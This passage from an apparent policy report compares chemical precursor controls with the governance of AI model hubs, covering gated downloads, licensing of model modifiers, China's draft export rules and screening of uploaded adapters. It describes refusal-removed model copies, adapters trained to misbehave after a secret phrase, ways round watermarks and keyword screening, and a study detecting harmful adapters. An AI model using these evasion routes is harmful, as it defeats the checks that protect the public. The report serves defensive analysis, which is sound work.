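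At the shop, the printmaker shows the licence and proof of identity, and the seller writes the amount sold on the licence, where the next seller will see it. For an order placed through an online marketplace, the seller must make the same checks, and the marketplace must take measures to help ensure that its sellers do.

The duties continue after delivery. The printmaker must report a significant loss or theft within 24 hours and can't lawfully give the bottle to a friend who has no licence. When the acid runs out, the printmaker has to go back to a seller, and by then the authority may have withdrawn the licence.

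An official and a shopkeeper examine this purchase, and a police officer may do so later if the bottle is found in the wrong hands. The marketplace rule is the part a model hub could copy most directly, because a hub also connects suppliers with users without owning the stock. Applying the rule to hubs is an extrapolation from chemical law.

### How gating works

Hugging Face lets uploaders require users to request access to a model, which is a little like requiring a licence. Its *Hub documentation* calls these gated models. Gating is off unless the uploader turns it on. Approval is then automatic by default, so anyone with an account who agrees to share their contact information gets the files at once. The uploader can instead choose to review each request manually.

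The identity check is weak. According to Hugging Face, an applicant for a gated data set shares their username and email address with its authors, who may ask for more in a form. An applicant can type any employer or research purpose into the form. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart appealed against a rejection by naming a university and a robotics project and asking whether further information would help. An impostor could write the same message as an honest student, and the reader may have no good way to tell them apart.

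Research databases use a stronger check. Özcan and colleagues point to dbGaP, an American archive of genetic and health data, as a model for sharing powerful AI models with vetted researchers. Scientists apply for restricted dbGaP data through an institution, where an official signs the request and accepts responsibility for how the scientist handles the data. Hugging Face grants access only to individual users. This makes it simple to remove one person, but no employer has vouched for that person or stands to lose anything if the files leak.

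Hugging Face also leaves decisions about access to the uploader. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user whom Meta had turned down learned that Hugging Face does not normally intervene. In another thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user had waited a long time for Meta to approve access to several Llama models. A reply recommended ungated copies that another organisation had uploaded to the same site, so for those models the gate delayed only people who used the official page.

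### After the download

An uploader can withdraw a user's access at any time, but this only prevents further downloads. There is no technical barrier to sharing a file that has already been downloaded, so the uploader has to rely on the licence terms. Özcan and colleagues describe alleged military uses of Meta's open-weight models that Meta's terms prohibited, and conclude that such terms offer little practical security once the weights are public.

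A hub could at least make leaks traceable. Infinitely many different files can hold the same adapter, so the hub could give each approved user a different version and match a leaked copy to an account. But a user can easily remove this mark by multiplying the adapter's two matrices together and splitting the product into two new ones. Marking files this way would still catch careless leakers and perhaps deter some nervous ones. Özcan and colleagues hope that better tracing and watermarking will eventually make it safer to release more capable models, but they concede that people can get round the current techniques.

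### Refusal-removed models behind a gate

Some people who upload models with refusals removed choose to restrict who can download them. The uploader of one such copy of GLM-5.2 reviews every access request by hand, describes the model as dangerous and states that "Non Researchers are excluded". The uploader does not explain on the page how applicants should prove they are researchers.

This gate probably keeps out people who are merely curious and don't want to write to a stranger. It also lets the uploader turn away someone who states an alarming purpose. But it restricts only the edited file. The original GLM-5.2 and methods for removing refusals are public, and the uploader's public page describes part of how the edit works.

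Another problem with leaving this to uploaders is that they decide who is fit to have a dangerous item they made themselves, with no duty to anyone and nobody reviewing their decisions. The official who grants the printmaker's licence, by contrast, gains nothing from the sale. A conscientious uploader may do this well, but a less scrupulous one could approve everybody, or use the approval process to collect the names of people who want a model that will help with anything.

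Voluntary gating therefore does some good with little burden, mostly by making models less convenient to download. It would help more if the hub required it for this whole class of model and checked applicants itself, though the benefit would still be limited because people could download the original without approval.

### Who should carry the duties

Whoever designs a licensing scheme for models has to decide whether to regulate the company that trained the base model, the person who changed it, or both. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares these options. Its appendix includes a case study of chemicals and food, two industries in which regulators use controls near the source to prevent later misuse and contamination. The case study is one of the few published comparisons similar to the one in this report.

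#### Rules for people who modify models

The best argument for directly regulating those who modify models is that their changes raise the risk. If only the original developer has duties, a regulator who learns that someone has removed a model's safeguards may be unable to act against that person. A company could also set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on material that the parent is not allowed to use.

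Williams and colleagues sketch a narrow registration requirement for people who modify AI models. It would apply only if the base model is already regulated, and only to people who knowingly weaken its safeguards significantly or have other reasons to think their change creates an unacceptable risk. These people would have to register with an authority and state which model they changed, how they changed it, and what they intend to do with it. They would also have to show that the risk remains acceptable or that they have taken measures to contain it.

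This resembles DEA registration plus an end-use declaration. It would cover most makers of refusal-removed models, at least on paper, since they usually advertise what they have done. If only the most powerful models are regulated, it would miss most likeness adapters, because image models would seldom qualify. A teacher whose chemistry adapter accidentally weakened a model's refusals wouldn't have to register for that reason. But the researchers suggest that regulators could treat much greater ability in a high-risk field as a warning sign. Chemistry is presumably such a field, so a very good teaching adapter might still need registration.

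The main objection is the number of people involved. When Williams and colleagues wrote, Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many modified from others. That number has since more than tripled. Most uploaders have no compliance department, and many don't use their real names. Having to register might lead honest small developers to give up or move elsewhere, and malicious ones would not register. Penalties would also deter an anonymous uploader less than a chemical distributor, because the uploader can lose only an account and can open another.

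#### Rules for the original developer

Developers of large models are few, well funded and easy to find. Many of those that keep their weights private already monitor how customers use their models and restrict fine-tuning, so a legal duty would mostly bring the others up to the same standard. Developers can also test before release how much worse a model becomes after someone tampers with it. For these reasons, Williams and colleagues expect rules on the original developer to be necessary. They would add voluntary guidance for those who modify models, and wait for evidence of harm before imposing duties on them.

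Proponents of these duties acknowledge that many are impractical for open models. A company can screen the customers of its own fine-tuning service, but once it publishes the weights, it has no customers to screen. It can still be required to assess beforehand what people could turn the model into, and not to release it if the potential harm is serious enough. That is a serious duty, but it is more like deciding whether to sell a chemical at all than like licensing a chemical dealer.

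Williams and colleagues leave the role of hubs to future research. This is a large gap because hubs are this trade's closest equivalent to wholesalers.

#### Shared compliance

Under Hacker and Holweg's proposal, the original developer would test the base model with standard benchmarks and publish the results. Whoever modifies the model would test the new version for its intended setting. A public database would record models and their modifications. Small firms would have simpler procedures but keep full legal liability.

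They argue that the developer and the modifier both contribute to any output of a modified model, so neither can test it properly alone. The developer can't foresee every use, and the modifier may not know what was in the training data. They also want strong duties for the original developer, because one company can fix a problem that a thousand others would otherwise have to fix themselves.

The proposal suits a bank that fine-tunes a model with its developer's documentation at hand, but it suits an anonymous adapter much less well, because there may be nobody willing to do the second half of the testing. The division of blame could also favour developers too much. Hacker and Holweg suggest that a fault can reasonably be attributed to the later change if the base model behaves well under standard test conditions. But a model like GLM-5.3, whose refusals are easy to get round, could pass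 a standard test, leaving the modifier with all the blame for a weakness that was already in the base model.

#### Graded release

Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, want a model's openness to be proportional to how safe its developer has shown it to be. Most models could stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeds a risk threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where people can run experiments without having a copy of the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open release.

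The strength of this approach is that it applies the control while someone still has a choice to make. Sandboxes also prevent onward sharing, because the user has no file to pass on, but researchers can't change or inspect the model as freely.

A cautious developer's voluntary thresholds achieve little if a competitor publishes something equivalent. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a possible risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's openly released R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is loose because those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk. Still, a voluntary system would depend on the least careful company able to build a strong model. A government could make the thresholds binding, but only for developers in its jurisdiction.

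### China's draft export controls

China has begun building a licensing system that covers open-weight models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The public could comment until 15 November.

Exporters already have to register under *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), in which the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announced the plan. This interim duty took effect on the day of publication and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It applies to anyone who transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there. It also covers technology whose owner comes under foreign control. The exporter must declare the technology's recipient, destination country, intended use and price, on a form similar to those used for chemical exports.

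Of the 40 technologies, 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence. MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an official Q&A, lists AI that generates and alters malicious code among the banned technologies and AI that helps find software flaws among those needing a licence. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface would not, presumably because the weights stay where they are.

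The draft uses thresholds and purpose rules as well as a list. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, mentions indicators such as more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a capability ranking in the world's top ten. Some AI agents would move from the restricted group to the banned group if their makers designed them mainly for sensitive uses such as defence. A model trained on what China classes as core national data could not leave the country, whatever its size. The computing figure is about 200 million times what the teacher's chemistry fine-tune would need, so ordinary adapters would fall far below it.

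In its answers, MOFCOM promises automatic licences for open-source releases, so a company can in effect release a model as soon as it has filed the declaration. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. By 22 October, two large developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

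For now, the system works more like an export notice than a licence, and the notice goes to the exporting government, not to the countries where people will download the model. The declaration also fits an open release awkwardly, because exporters are asked to name a recipient when anyone can download the model.

But the ministry would be able to refuse. The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was still allowing open releases while making clear that it could stop them. According to AsiaOne, officials had discussed in July restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If automatic approval ended, the state could block an open release before it happened. It might use that power to keep a commercial or military advantage as readily as to prevent misuse. The exemption for public technology also implies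 that the scheme could not be used to recall a model like GLM-5.3, whose weights were already available when the draft appeared.

### Before the first public copy

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied, an arrangement similar to a licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on a public message board, and anyone could then download them without Meta's approval.

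A simple calculation shows why this is likely. Suppose each approved user has a probability p of leaking the file, independently of the others. With n users, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each user independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with 20 users, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. Better vetting lowers the risk from each user, but a popular model would need extraordinarily reliable users. In the chemical trade, a dishonest customer diverts only their own share of the goods.

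A licence for a model component is most useful when few people need the component, nobody has published it and outsiders can't easily make their own. Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected security defenders met these conditions reasonably well, at least at first. The defenders also used the model without receiving its weights, so they couldn't leak them.

A model with its refusals removed meets the conditions only if the base model is still private. Before launch, a developer could give a few outside testers access to such a version, under contract and on its own servers. Once the base model is public, licensing the edited copy mainly spares honest researchers the work of making the edit themselves, and they have to identify themselves first.

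A licence could suit lawful uses of likeness adapters. An actor who wants a studio to use an adapter of their face could put the file behind a manual gate and approve the studio's staff by name. The actor knows who should have access and has good reason to refuse everyone else. But the gate protects only that file, and someone with a couple of dozen publicity photographs can make another adapter without asking anyone's permission.

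The teacher's textbook adapter should not need a licence. Its sources are in libraries, many people use it and anyone could repeat the training. A licence might be justified for a different chemistry adapter, such as one that a specialist laboratory had trained on years of unpublished results, giving a model abilities it could not get from public texts. Outsiders could not quickly reproduce that adapter, and the laboratory would know which colleagues had a reason to use it. The laboratory would have to decide on the restriction before uploading the file.

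## Sales records, suspicious-order reports and the screening of uploads

Licence checks take place before a sale, and most sales of regulated chemicals need no licence. Chemical law therefore also requires sellers to keep records, refuse sales above certain limits and report customers whose orders look suspicious. Hubs keep different kinds of records and have several ways of examining uploads.

### What makes a sale suspicious

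The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) is the explosives-precursor law that applied to the printmaker's nitric acid. Under it, a transaction is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds, after considering all the relevant factors, to suspect that someone intends to make explosives illegally with the chemical. Sellers should look out in particular for a customer who:

- seems unclear about the intended use;
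- seems unfamiliar with that use or can't explain it plausibly;
- wants quantities, combinations or concentrations that are uncommon for legitimate use;
- is unwilling to prove their identity, address or professional status;
- insists on an unusual way of paying, such as a large amount of cash.

The seller may choose whether to refuse a suspicious sale but must report it within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious, even if the customer left without buying anything. The report goes to a national contact point that operates day and night. It includes the details that caused the suspicion and, if possible, the customer's identity.

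This duty reaches much further than licensing, because it covers chemicals that anyone may buy, at nearly any concentration. A shop can sell weak hydrogen peroxide to the public without asking for a licence, but it must report a customer who wants forty bottles and can't explain why. The duty can also be extended to new chemicals fairly quickly, since the European Commission can add them to the reportable list by a delegated act, without a new regulation. A member state can require reporting for an unlisted chemical if it has reasonable grounds to think people could make explosives with it, although the Commission can overrule the measure within 60 days.

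Sellers of restricted chemicals must also ask professional customers for their trade and intended use, and judge whether the use fits the trade. They keep the answers for 18 months, because an attack may come long after the purchase.

American rules on pseudoephedrine are similar. DEA's notice *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Used in Illicit Methamphetamine Manufacture* (2025) tells businesses to report suspicious activity to the local DEA office orally as soon as practicable and in writing within 15 days. Signs of suspicious activity include an extraordinary quantity and an uncommon method of payment or delivery.

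### The duties of online marketplaces

An online marketplace for chemicals is the closest existing parallel to a model hub. Because the marketplace is only an intermediary, the EU regulation exempts it from some of a seller's duties, such as checking each customer's identity. The marketplace must still tell its sellers about their duties and help them comply, for instance by offering a tool for verifying licences.

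A marketplace, like a seller, must detect suspicious transactions and report them within 24 hours. Its procedures must be "appropriate, reasonable and proportionate" and suited to the online setting. For example, a marketplace can flag an account that orders several chemicals few people buy together, even though it can't observe a customer being vague about what the acid is for. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) are meant to help marketplaces and sellers apply the rules, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the regulation authoritatively.

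According to the regulation's preamble, these duties must not amount to a general obligation to monitor everything, and the regulation does not make a marketplace liable for missing a suspicious transaction if its detection procedures were adequate.

The explosives regulation's limit on liability would be useful for hubs. It protects a marketplace that has made reasonable checks, whereas section 72 of the British act protects a host while it doesn't know what a file is, which gives the host some reason not to look. Applying the regulation's rule to model files is an extrapolation from chemical law, but if a legislature did so, a hub would not be liable for adapters that a sensible screening program missed, though it might be liable if it had no program. The rule could also cover free downloads, because the regulation already counts any supply, "whether in return for payment or free of charge".

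### Purchase limits and shared logs

American law controls shop sales of pseudoephedrine more through fixed quantity limits than through the seller's judgement. *2014 Follow-up Report* (Mattson, 2014), an analysis for Tennessee's state auditor, gives the federal limits as 3.6 grams per person in a day and 9 grams in 30 days. By late 2013, ten states had set lower limits. Kentucky allowed 7.2 grams in 30 days and 24 grams in a year, compared with the 108 grams that the federal rule allows over twelve 30-day periods. Walmart chose an annual limit of 54 grams for its own stores.

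A shop can't enforce a personal limit if its logbook contains only its own sales. A customer who has reached the limit at one pharmacy can go to another, and the police will learn of it only if they compare the two logbooks. States therefore adopted shared electronic logs. The largest, the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), links pharmacies across the states that use it. When a clerk enters a sale, the system signals a block if the customer has already bought the maximum. It can also block buyers who are too young or who have a conviction for making methamphetamine.

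*Domestic Meth Labs*, by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), gives NPLEx's early figures. The Washington State figures come from automated reports in the Pharmacy Quality Assurance Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), which warn that the numbers may not be final.

| Where and when | Purchases | Blocked attempts | Blocked share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 states, 2011 | 15,479,147 | 435,406 | 2.7% |
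| 17 states, January to July 2012 | 18,729,125 | 500,031 | 2.6% |
| Washington State, 2025 | 953,945 | 42,509 | 4.3% |

The blocked share, measured in grams, ranged from 2% to 6% in the states that Mattson compared between 2010 and 2012, and was highest in Alabama. Some of the blocked customers were presumably buying for illegal laboratories, and others had bad allergies and had lost track of how much they had bought.

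Illegal producers soon got around the shared log by "smurfing". They recruit people who each buy no more than the legal amount, often at several shops, and then pool the purchases. Ten recruits can buy 90 grams in 30 days, and the log will list ten apparently ordinary customers. Recruits can profit from this, since GAO found that a box bought for $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100.

Police can also use the log to investigate. GAO describes a Tennessee task force that set the system to alert it whenever a certain suspect bought pseudoephedrine. After one alert, the officers established that the suspect had sold the medicine to a methamphetamine producer in Mississippi. An official in Iowa used the records mainly after police had identified a suspect, to estimate how much pseudoephedrine the person had diverted and to decide which shops' video recordings to request.

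Blocking sales made some police work harder. Indiana and Tennessee had earlier used systems that recorded excessive purchases without stopping them. An excessive purchase was an offence, so each record gave the police a named suspect and grounds for a search warrant. After NPLEx began blocking these sales, officers in both states said that identifying the people involved took more time and effort.

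A log can also go almost unread. Washington's system had 147 user accounts in 2025, but nobody logged in during November, and only one person did in December, making three searches. No watches on suspects were active in either month. The system still blocked 6,870 sales in those two months, because blocking doesn't require an investigator.

### What a hub can observe

A pharmacy knows who bought a medicine and how much. A hub usually knows less about its users but far more about its goods. It has the file, the account that uploaded it, the description, the tags, any sample images and the number of downloads. Some programs for training image adapters also record training details in the file, such as the most common words in the training images' captions. A person's name among those words strongly suggests a likeness adapter, but an uploader can delete these details without changing how the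 adapter works.

Hugging Face's records of base models are incomplete because uploaders fill in that field on the model's page themselves and can leave it blank. The gaps matter less for separate adapters, whose settings file normally names the base model. Full fine-tunes and merged models run without any such record, so the hub may need one of the ancestry tests described earlier to identify their base models.

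A hub can't observe what people do with a file after they download it, which makes most of the EU's signs of suspicion useless for downloads. A hub seldom asks about intended use, so it has few answers to check for plausibility. Most downloads are free, one copy is enough for any purpose, and anonymity is normal.

Only the warning sign of unusual combinations transfers reasonably well to AI model components. An account that downloads both a portrait adapter and one for realistic nudity fits a recognisable pattern, but it may belong to someone who downloads hundreds of adapters and never uses most of them. A hub that also runs adapters on its own servers can detect misuse much more easily, because it receives every prompt and can check every image.

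A hub that only distributes files would do better to watch uploaders. Reasonable grounds for suspicion might include a new account that posts adapters of many private individuals, an uploader whose earlier files the hub has removed, or a page with instructions for combining two files into something the hub forbids. These signs are adapted from the EU's list, and no law yet contains them.

### Screening uploads

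#### Matching known files

The check that takes the least computation compares an upload's fingerprint with those of files the hub has already removed. An ordinary processor can calculate the fingerprint of a 6-megabyte adapter in roughly a hundredth of a second. This check catches only exact copies. The comparison of weight changes described earlier also catches lightly altered copies, but neither method can identify a newly trained adapter unless its weights resemble those of a file the hub has already seen.

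#### Reading descriptions

A language model could read the descriptions of all 3 million models on Hugging Face for $150, assuming that a description averages 500 tokens and that reading costs ten cents per million tokens. This would find uploaders who advertise what their file does, and many do because they want people to find and download it.

The method depends on the uploader's honesty. It would flag a safety researcher who writes that a model no longer refuses harmful requests, but might not flag someone who uploads the same file as a "creative writing assistant". If uploaders learn which words lead to removal, they will write vaguer descriptions, and ordinary users will find it harder to know what they are downloading.

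#### Running the adapter with test prompts

A hub can learn more by loading an adapter with its base model and putting requests to it. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tried both this method and an inspection of the weights alone. Paul, an independent researcher, made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta:

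- Ten harmless adapters learned from good answers.
- Eight learned from pairs of answers to prefer the more harmful one.
- Six learned in the same way to prefer the less helpful one.
- Ten involved no training. Paul calculated a change meant to weaken refusals or encourage flattery and wrote it directly into the adapter.
- Four were left over from an earlier trial.

The behaviour test consisted of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. Llama Guard, a small model built to classify unsafe text, judged whether each answer complied. Paul then had GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, judge a sample of the answers.

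| Adapters | Harmful compliance, judged by Llama Guard | Check by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 11.2% | Baseline |
| Trained to prefer harmful answers | 26.6% | 11.3 points above baseline |
| Trained to prefer unhelpful answers | 15.3% | 2.8 points above baseline |
| Written directly, without training | 99.4% | None of 300 answers harmful |

The judges disagreed completely about the adapters that Paul had written directly. These adapters had broken the model, which repeated meaningless fragments that Llama Guard classified as unsafe. A hub that relied on Llama Guard alone would have ranked these useless adapters as its most dangerous files.

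Llama Guard also missed some harmful answers. With the adapter trained longest on harmful preferences, the model twice declined a request and then offered related help that served the same goal. Even with harmless adapters, the model complied with some hateful requests that sounded educational, so a hub can't expect a score of zero and has to compare each adapter with its base model.

The number of requests affects how much a score can establish. If an adapter complies with a fraction p of n independent requests, the standard error of its score, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is:

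√(p(1 − p)/n)

At the harmless adapters' rate of 11.2%, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points with 330 requests and 7 points with 20. The 15-point rise from harmful training is clear in the full test but could easily be due to chance in a test of 20 requests. The 4-point rise from unhelpful training would be hard to confirm for any single adapter even with 330 requests.

At two seconds per answer, the full test takes 11 minutes. Testing 3 million models would take one processor 63 years, or a thousand processors 23 days, and large models would need more expensive machines. A rich hub that tests only new or suspicious-looking uploads could afford this, but a volunteer site probably couldn't afford to test every upload.

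Testers can find only the behaviour their requests provoke. The 330 requests concerned harmful compliance, so testers using them would barely detect the adapters that Paul had deliberately made less helpful. A maker can also train an adapter to misbehave only after a secret phrase, or only alongside another adapter, and a hub can't test every pair. Testing for chemistry also requires someone who can tell whether the answers are right.

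#### Inspecting the weights alone

Paul's other method never runs the model. It starts with the adapter's change to a weight matrix, BA, and splits it into simple parts by a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term changes the matrix in one independent direction. The vectors u and v give the direction, and σ gives its strength. The terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest. Each of Paul's adapters changed 56 matrices. The adapters had rank 8, so the change to each matrix had at most eight terms.

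Paul measured the overall size of each change, how evenly its strength was spread, and how closely its main directions matched the average of the harmless adapters. One measure of spread is the stable rank:

(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁²

Two terms of equal strength give a stable rank of 2. If their strengths are 3 and 1, the stable rank is (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.1, because one direction accounts for nearly all of the change.

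A simple statistical classifier trained on measurements of 23 adapters sorted 11 others into harmless and altered without a mistake. It could also separate adapters trained towards harmful answers from those trained towards unhelpful ones. The directions of the changes were the most informative measurements, while their size mostly reflected how long Paul had trained an adapter rather than the purpose of the training.

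These results are less impressive than a perfect score suggests. A classifier that is right only 76% of the time would still get 11 out of 11 about once in twenty tries. The adapters within each harmful or unhelpful group also had the same settings and random seed and differed mainly in how long they had trained, so the classifier had often been trained on an adapter very similar to the one it was classifying. Paul made the harmless adapters by a different training method from the others, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the method. There was no harmless adapter made by the other method to check this.

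The classifier failed when Paul applied it to adapters made by a method absent from its training data. It gave every directly written adapter a lower danger score than every adapter trained on the reversed preferences. Paul concludes that a hub would need a separately calibrated detector for each known method of making adapters, and a general alarm for unknown ones. The directly written adapters produced only gibberish, so the result does not show how the classifier would score a working adapter made by another method.

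A high danger score also didn't always mean harmful behaviour. Harmless adapters scored near 0.001 and preference-trained ones near 0.999. The preference-trained group included adapters trained to be unhelpful, which complied with harmful requests only slightly more often than the harmless ones. A hub looking for harm would have to count these unhelpful adapters as false positives. The teacher's chemistry adapter might get a high score too, because its weight changes could look quite unlike those of adapters trained on ordinary conversation.

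The study also leaves out the most obvious target, edits that remove refusals, which usually change different matrices from the ones Paul examined. All 38 adapters had the same base model. Adapters that strangers made for their own reasons, on many base models, would be a much harder test.

Inspecting weights takes little computing time, however. If each adapter takes a second, one processor could examine 3 million in 35 days. A hub could use inspection to decide which uploads to test with prompts first, but removing a file because of its weights alone would be hard to justify on this evidence.

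### Sharing reports between hubs

Uploaders can move between hubs as easily as pseudoephedrine buyers move between pharmacies. After one hub deletes an adapter, the uploader can post it on another within minutes. If hubs shared the fingerprints of files they removed, other hubs could immediately block exact copies, and the shared list would contain no personal data. Hubs could also share short numerical summaries of the weights to catch altered copies. They would have to avoid sharing the files themselves, because possessing some of them will be a crime in Britain once section 72 is in force.

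A shared log of downloads would be much less useful. NPLEx adds up grams until a customer reaches a limit, but adapters have no such limit, so the log would mostly record what millions of people had looked at. The EU's explosives regulation treats passing on customers' data as an interference with their right to privacy and allows it only for suspicious transactions. Each hub could instead keep its own upload and download records for a fixed time, as EU sellers do, and let investigators request them after a crime.

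A shared list of banned uploaders would be hard to enforce. A pharmacist checks an official identity document, but a hub may have only an email address, which the uploader can replace.

Hubs would also have to agree on what an entry means. NPLEx applies a numerical rule, so every pharmacy gets the same result. Deciding whether to remove an adapter requires judgement, and hubs have different policies. One may ban all adapters of real people, while another accepts an actor's adapter of their own face. If every hub copied every removal, the strictest policy would apply everywhere and a single mistake would delete a harmless file from all of them. A shared entry should therefore include the reason for removal, and the receiving hub should make its own decision unless the file is plainly illegal.

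#### Who would receive the reports

Chemical sellers report to a single known authority, such as the DEA or a national contact point. Governments exchange information on incidents through an INCB platform. INCB also runs a voluntary system through which 66 importing governments regularly receive notices about shipments of unlisted chemicals. Voluntary sharing among hubs could likewise cover files that are legal but that several hubs find worrying.

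The obvious recipients of reports about generators of child abuse images are the police and specialist hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Hubs could report generators of sexual images of adults to the police. Reports about language models with their refusals removed have no equally obvious recipient, because the files are mostly legal and the police could do little with the reports. A technical body such as CAISI could make some use of the totals, for instance to learn which base models people alter most and how soon after release.

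Some of the monitoring could happen without the hubs' cooperation. In 2024, INCB began monitoring online markets for suspicious offers of precursors. Most pages on a model hub are public too, so an outside organisation could read the descriptions and, if the law allowed it to hold the files, test them.

Whoever receives the reports could get too many, as may have happened with controlled drugs in Washington State. Drug wholesalers there had to report every suspicious order within five business days and file a "zero report" for any month without one. The rules did not define "suspicious order", and the Pharmacy Quality Assurance Commission (2025) said it believed firms might be over-reporting as a result. It proposed a definition based on unusual size, frequency or pattern, compared with the customer's own history and with similar customers. Firms would report only when they had dropped a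 customer over a suspicious order or refused a new customer because of the risk of diversion, and they would no longer file zero reports.

Hubs would face the same problem on a larger scale. If screening flagged 1% of Hugging Face's models, it would produce 30,000 flags, and most could be wrong because harmful files are rare. A sensible rule would follow Washington's proposal and require a report only after a hub had removed a file or closed an account for suspected abuse. The EU's 24-hour limit would then be workable, since it would start when a person reached a decision, not when a program raised a flag.

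Deleting a file immediately also warns its uploader, and investigators may lose leads as a result, as police in Indiana and Tennessee did when pseudoephedrine sales were blocked. But police can't follow a downloaded file the way they can follow a box of pseudoephedrine to a laboratory. Leaving an abusive adapter online to see who downloads it would give those people permanent copies, so the hub should remove the file and preserve the records for investigators.

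## What precursor controls have achieved

The best evidence on precursor controls comes from methamphetamine in the United States. Illegal producers there relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which only large industrial plants make. Governments tightened access to both chemicals several times after 1988, and each change let researchers compare the drug market before and after.

### Closing two suppliers in 1995

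In mid-1995 American authorities shut down two companies whose precursors were going to illegal laboratories. The companies had probably supplied more than half the precursors used nationally. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effects.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | From 90% to 20% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
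| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Down 50% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Down 35% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime, although many police agencies blamed the drug for thefts and assaults.

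Few drug policies have had such a large effect so quickly. But the study covers only one event, so anything else that happened in 1995 could have contributed. Hospital admissions for heroin and cocaine did not change, which rules out a general decline in drug use. However, a federal law that tightened the rules on ephedrine tablets also took effect that year, and other researchers credited it with a fall in purity of 68 percentage points, almost exactly the 70 points that Dobkin and Nicosia attributed to the closures. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) count the law and the closures as two separate successes in their systematic review, *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, but the two probably contributed to the same collapse.

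### Limits on cold medicines

Illegal producers responded to each federal law by switching to a form of the chemical it did not cover. The 1988 act controlled ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder but not as tablets, so producers bought tablets. Congress then restricted tablets but exempted those in blister packs, which producers began buying instead. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states closed this gap by limiting shop sales of cold medicines, shortly before the federal limits described earlier.

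The states acted at different times, which allows a better test than the events of 1995. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the following model, and published the study in a journal the next year:

Yₛₜ = β × OTCₛₜ + αₛ + γₜ + εₛₜ

Y is an outcome, such as the number of laboratories the police discovered, in state s and month t. OTC is 0 before the state's law on over-the-counter sales and 1 afterwards, and β is the effect of the law. The term α accounts for lasting differences between states, γ for anything that affected the whole country in a given month, and ε for the remaining variation. If discoveries fall from 20 to 10 in a state with a new law, and from 20 to 16 in a state without one, the estimated effect of the law is a fall of 6, because the other 4 would have happened anyway. Subtracting the fall that would have happened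 anyway was important here because the number of laboratories was already falling nationally before most of the laws took effect.

Dobkin and colleagues found that the laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36%, or about five a month in an average state. The number fell by 32% among the smallest laboratories, 54% among those that could make two to eight ounces at a time, and 22% among larger ones, though this last drop could have been chance. The states lost about a quarter of their total production capacity.

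These figures count laboratories that the police found, and the same laws may have helped the police find them. If a law halved the number of laboratories but its sales logs made the police 10% more likely to find each remaining one, discoveries would fall by only 45%. The true reduction may therefore be somewhat larger than 36%.

Methamphetamine consumption did not measurably change. Workplace drug tests and hospital tests, both of which closely match survey estimates of use from state to state, showed no significant effect. The price stayed within about $3 of its earlier average of $49 a gram, and purity, if anything, rose slightly.

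This is probably because small American laboratories made only a minority of the supply, and producers in Mexico replaced what was lost. The DEA estimated that laboratories making less than ten pounds at a time supplied 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. If the laws removed a quarter of that and imports did not rise, total supply would have fallen by about 9%. The workplace tests could rule out a fall in use of 10% or more but might have missed a fall of 9%, so the laws may have reduced consumption slightly.

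Freylejer and Orr, whose 2023 study Giommoni and colleagues summarise, found that prices rose by 30–55%, depending on distance from the Mexican border. They estimate that the controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but that imports prevented 62–83% of the price increase that would otherwise have followed. They disagree with Dobkin and colleagues about prices but agree that supply moved abroad.

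Closing small laboratories was worthwhile in itself because they leave toxic waste in houses and gardens. The states had also hoped to reduce drug use, but the laws had little effect on it.

### Which controls worked

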